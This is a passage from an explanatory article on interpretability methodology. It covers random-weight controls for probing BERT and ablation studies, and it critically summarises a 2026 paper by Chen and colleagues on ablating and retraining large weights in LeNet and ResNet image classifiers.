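*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. Some combinations of the network's activations still correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative (p < 0.05). A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but it would not explain the paper's other result, that a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance from the same random network. The probe's success is real, since even random weights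 pass on some information about the words, but it doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. A probe's performance should therefore be compared with its performance on a random network rather than with chance.

Causal methods need this control too, since earlier studies that the paper cites found plausible circuits and causal explanations in random networks. But it is harder to use with ablation scores. An untrained network with ten classes is right about 10% of the time, and ablating any group leaves it at about 10%. Every score is near zero because the network has no performance to lose, so comparing a trained network's scores with these is uninformative.

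A more useful control is to keep the random weights and train only the output layer, which can be enough for the network to perform well above chance. The researcher then chooses and ablates groups in the same way as in the fully trained network. The neurons that respond most to owls will quite likely again have a high score on owls and low scores elsewhere, because the output layer will have given large weights to whichever neurons happened to respond to owls. If so, the pattern is not evidence that training built an owl group in the earlier layers. The ablation scores are still correct, because both networks use their chosen neurons to recognise owls.

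*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons that need no retraining, including networks with random weights in one block of layers and random rotations of a layer's activations. Each tests something different. Zhou and colleagues used random rotations as their control for single neurons.

### Retraining after ablation

Retraining the network after ablating G shows whether other neurons can learn to replace it, which matters for pruning. But even a full recovery in accuracy is no evidence that the intact network didn't use G, because ablating G lowered accuracy before retraining.

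In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues used both ablation and retraining to test the common assumption that large weights are the important ones. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, or connection, so ablating one is a much smaller intervention than switching off a whole neuron. They tested LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes.

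Chen and colleagues first ablated weights one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only slightly more than 25% of the most important tenth of weights were also in the largest tenth, whereas unrelated rankings would share 10%. They acknowledge that the importance ranking is unreliable for the two ResNets, because removing one of millions of weights changes accuracy no more than noise does.

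Changing many weights together had clearer effects. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Scaling the weights by the same proportion gave even bigger differences, but scaling changes large weights more than small ones.

Chen and colleagues then divided the weights into ten equal parts by size, set one part to zero and kept it there while retraining the rest for 20 epochs. The two ResNets recovered from removing any part except the largest weights. Without those, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10%, which is chance. (The paper's abstract gives a much smaller drop in accuracy, of 10–20%.) Most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. When they ablated other bands within the largest tenth, accuracy recovered almost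 fully.

The recoveries show that these networks can relearn the task without most of their large weights. The failure is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that lost capacity may partly explain it, but 90% of the weights were still available, and Barrett and colleagues report that ablation studies have removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss. Perhaps retraining got stuck because too little signal reached the later layers.

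Another possible cause is the factor batch normalisation uses to scale each channel. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 of these factors, or 0.04% of its parameters, and they are usually much larger than ordinary weights. If the ranking included them, ablating the top 0.1% would have permanently switched off whole channels. This would also fit the result for LeNet, which has no batch normalisation in its original form and stayed above chance. Training a ResNet from scratch without the ablated weights would help show whether they are irreplaceable or the retraining failed. Chen and colleagues also report no variation between runs, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

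Retraining needs far more data than scoring. Chen and colleagues used 80% of each dataset, or 48,000 labelled images, for training. Someone with only 200 labelled examples could instead retrain the ablated network to reproduce the intact network's outputs on unlabelled images, and keep the 200 to measure whether accuracy recovers. Random control groups should go through the same retraining, because the result would suggest that G is harder to replace than other groups of its size only if accuracy recovers less for G than for the controls.
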